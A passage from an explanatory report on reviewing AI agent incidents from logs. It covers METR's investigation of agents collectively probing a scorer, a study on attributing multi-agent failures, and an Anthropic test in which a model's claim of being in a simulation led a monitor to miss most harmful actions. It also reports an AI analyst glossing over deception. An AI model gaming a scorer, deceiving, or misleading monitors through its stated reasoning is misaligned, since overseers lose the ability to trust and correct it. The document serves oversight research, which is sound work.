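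Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They established the order of events, estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

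The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One AI analyst summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to check the first, suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem. The investigators noticed this by going back to the evidence, but they couldn't do that for every transcript.

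METR wants outside investigators looking for the causes of such an incident to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. Of these, only the transcripts depend on logging. Even a perfect log of July's events would not show whether the agents had learned this behaviour during training months earlier.

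### Finding the decisive mistake in a full log

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well people and AI models can explain a failure from its full log. They collected logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Each system had failed to answer a practical question, such as one that required searching the web. For 184 failures, human experts identified the agent responsible, the step at which it made the decisive mistake, and the reason.

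They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

where the steps before t stay the same and the later ones adjust to the correction. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest counts. Suppose one of the lender's agents retrieves the wrong customer's credit report at step 3, and another relies on it to cut the limit at step 7. If the right report would have led them to leave the limit alone, the decisive mistake was at step 3, although the harm happened at step 7.

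The three experts judged which mistake had caused each failure by reading the logs, without correcting each mistake and rerunning the task to check. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. To judge a web search, they sometimes had to visit the same sites to see whether the information had been available. Even with complete logs, they marked between 15 and 30 percent of their labels as uncertain, and they had to discuss some cases to resolve disagreements.

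Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using three methods. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows how often it was right without being given the correct answer to the original question, which reviewers usually don't have. The short logs have at most 10 steps, and the long ones, which come from a hand-designed system called Magentic-One, have up to 130.

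| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| One step at a time | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Repeated halving | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |

On short logs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the right step. The paper's headline figures, 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step, are slightly higher because they average these results with tests in which the model knew the correct answer. The agent figure comes from reading everything at once and the step figure from reading one step at a time, the best method for each task.

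Combining methods worked better on the long logs. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then checked only that agent's steps. This raised its accuracy in finding the exact step to about 12 percent but used nearly nine times as much text as a single reading. Accuracy rose more when the researchers accepted any answer within five steps of the experts' label. Reading the whole log at once was then right 43 percent of the time. A reviewer could use such an answer to decide where to start reading.

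Accuracy fell as logs grew, and in logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at identifying the exact step was near zero. Anthropic's transcripts had as many as 2,000 actions. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. Models have improved greatly since then, so these percentages probably understate what a current model can do. But the 2026 investigations used much newer models on much longer records, and the human investigators still could not fully rely on the models.

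The methods were more useful for finding patterns than for explaining single failures. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive mistakes. A lender could use this kind of analysis to find which part of its system most needs repair, but the analysis is less reliable for telling a customer why the lender cut a particular limit.

### Missing records and unreadable ones

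A missing record and a record that nobody can interpret need different remedies. If the software never saved the draft of a police report, reviewers cannot determine who wrote a given sentence, but saving the draft is easy and solves most of the problem. Anthropic already had nearly everything Claude Mythos 5 wrote, so more text would have done little to explain the model's motives. Anthropic learned more by changing the evidence in the transcript and running the model again.

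The plaintiffs in the Tesla case at least knew that the crash data were missing and kept asking for them. Anthropic based its July explanation on detailed transcripts, which contained no sign that it had misunderstood the models' reasons. A company in that position could give prosecutors a reliable account of what its AI did and still be wrong about why the AI did it.

A model's recorded reasoning can make its actions harder to interpret. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. But the monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because that model had described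 the harm in its reasoning. A reviewer should probably form a view from the actions and results before reading the agent's reasons.

Reading the records may limit reviews more than storing them does. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, or roughly $300 per transcript, although that sum also paid for experiments. If the lender's experts took 27 minutes per case, as the labellers did, they would need about 95 hours to review the 212 limit changes its agent made in one night. Storing the traces of those changes for a year would cost only a few dollars.
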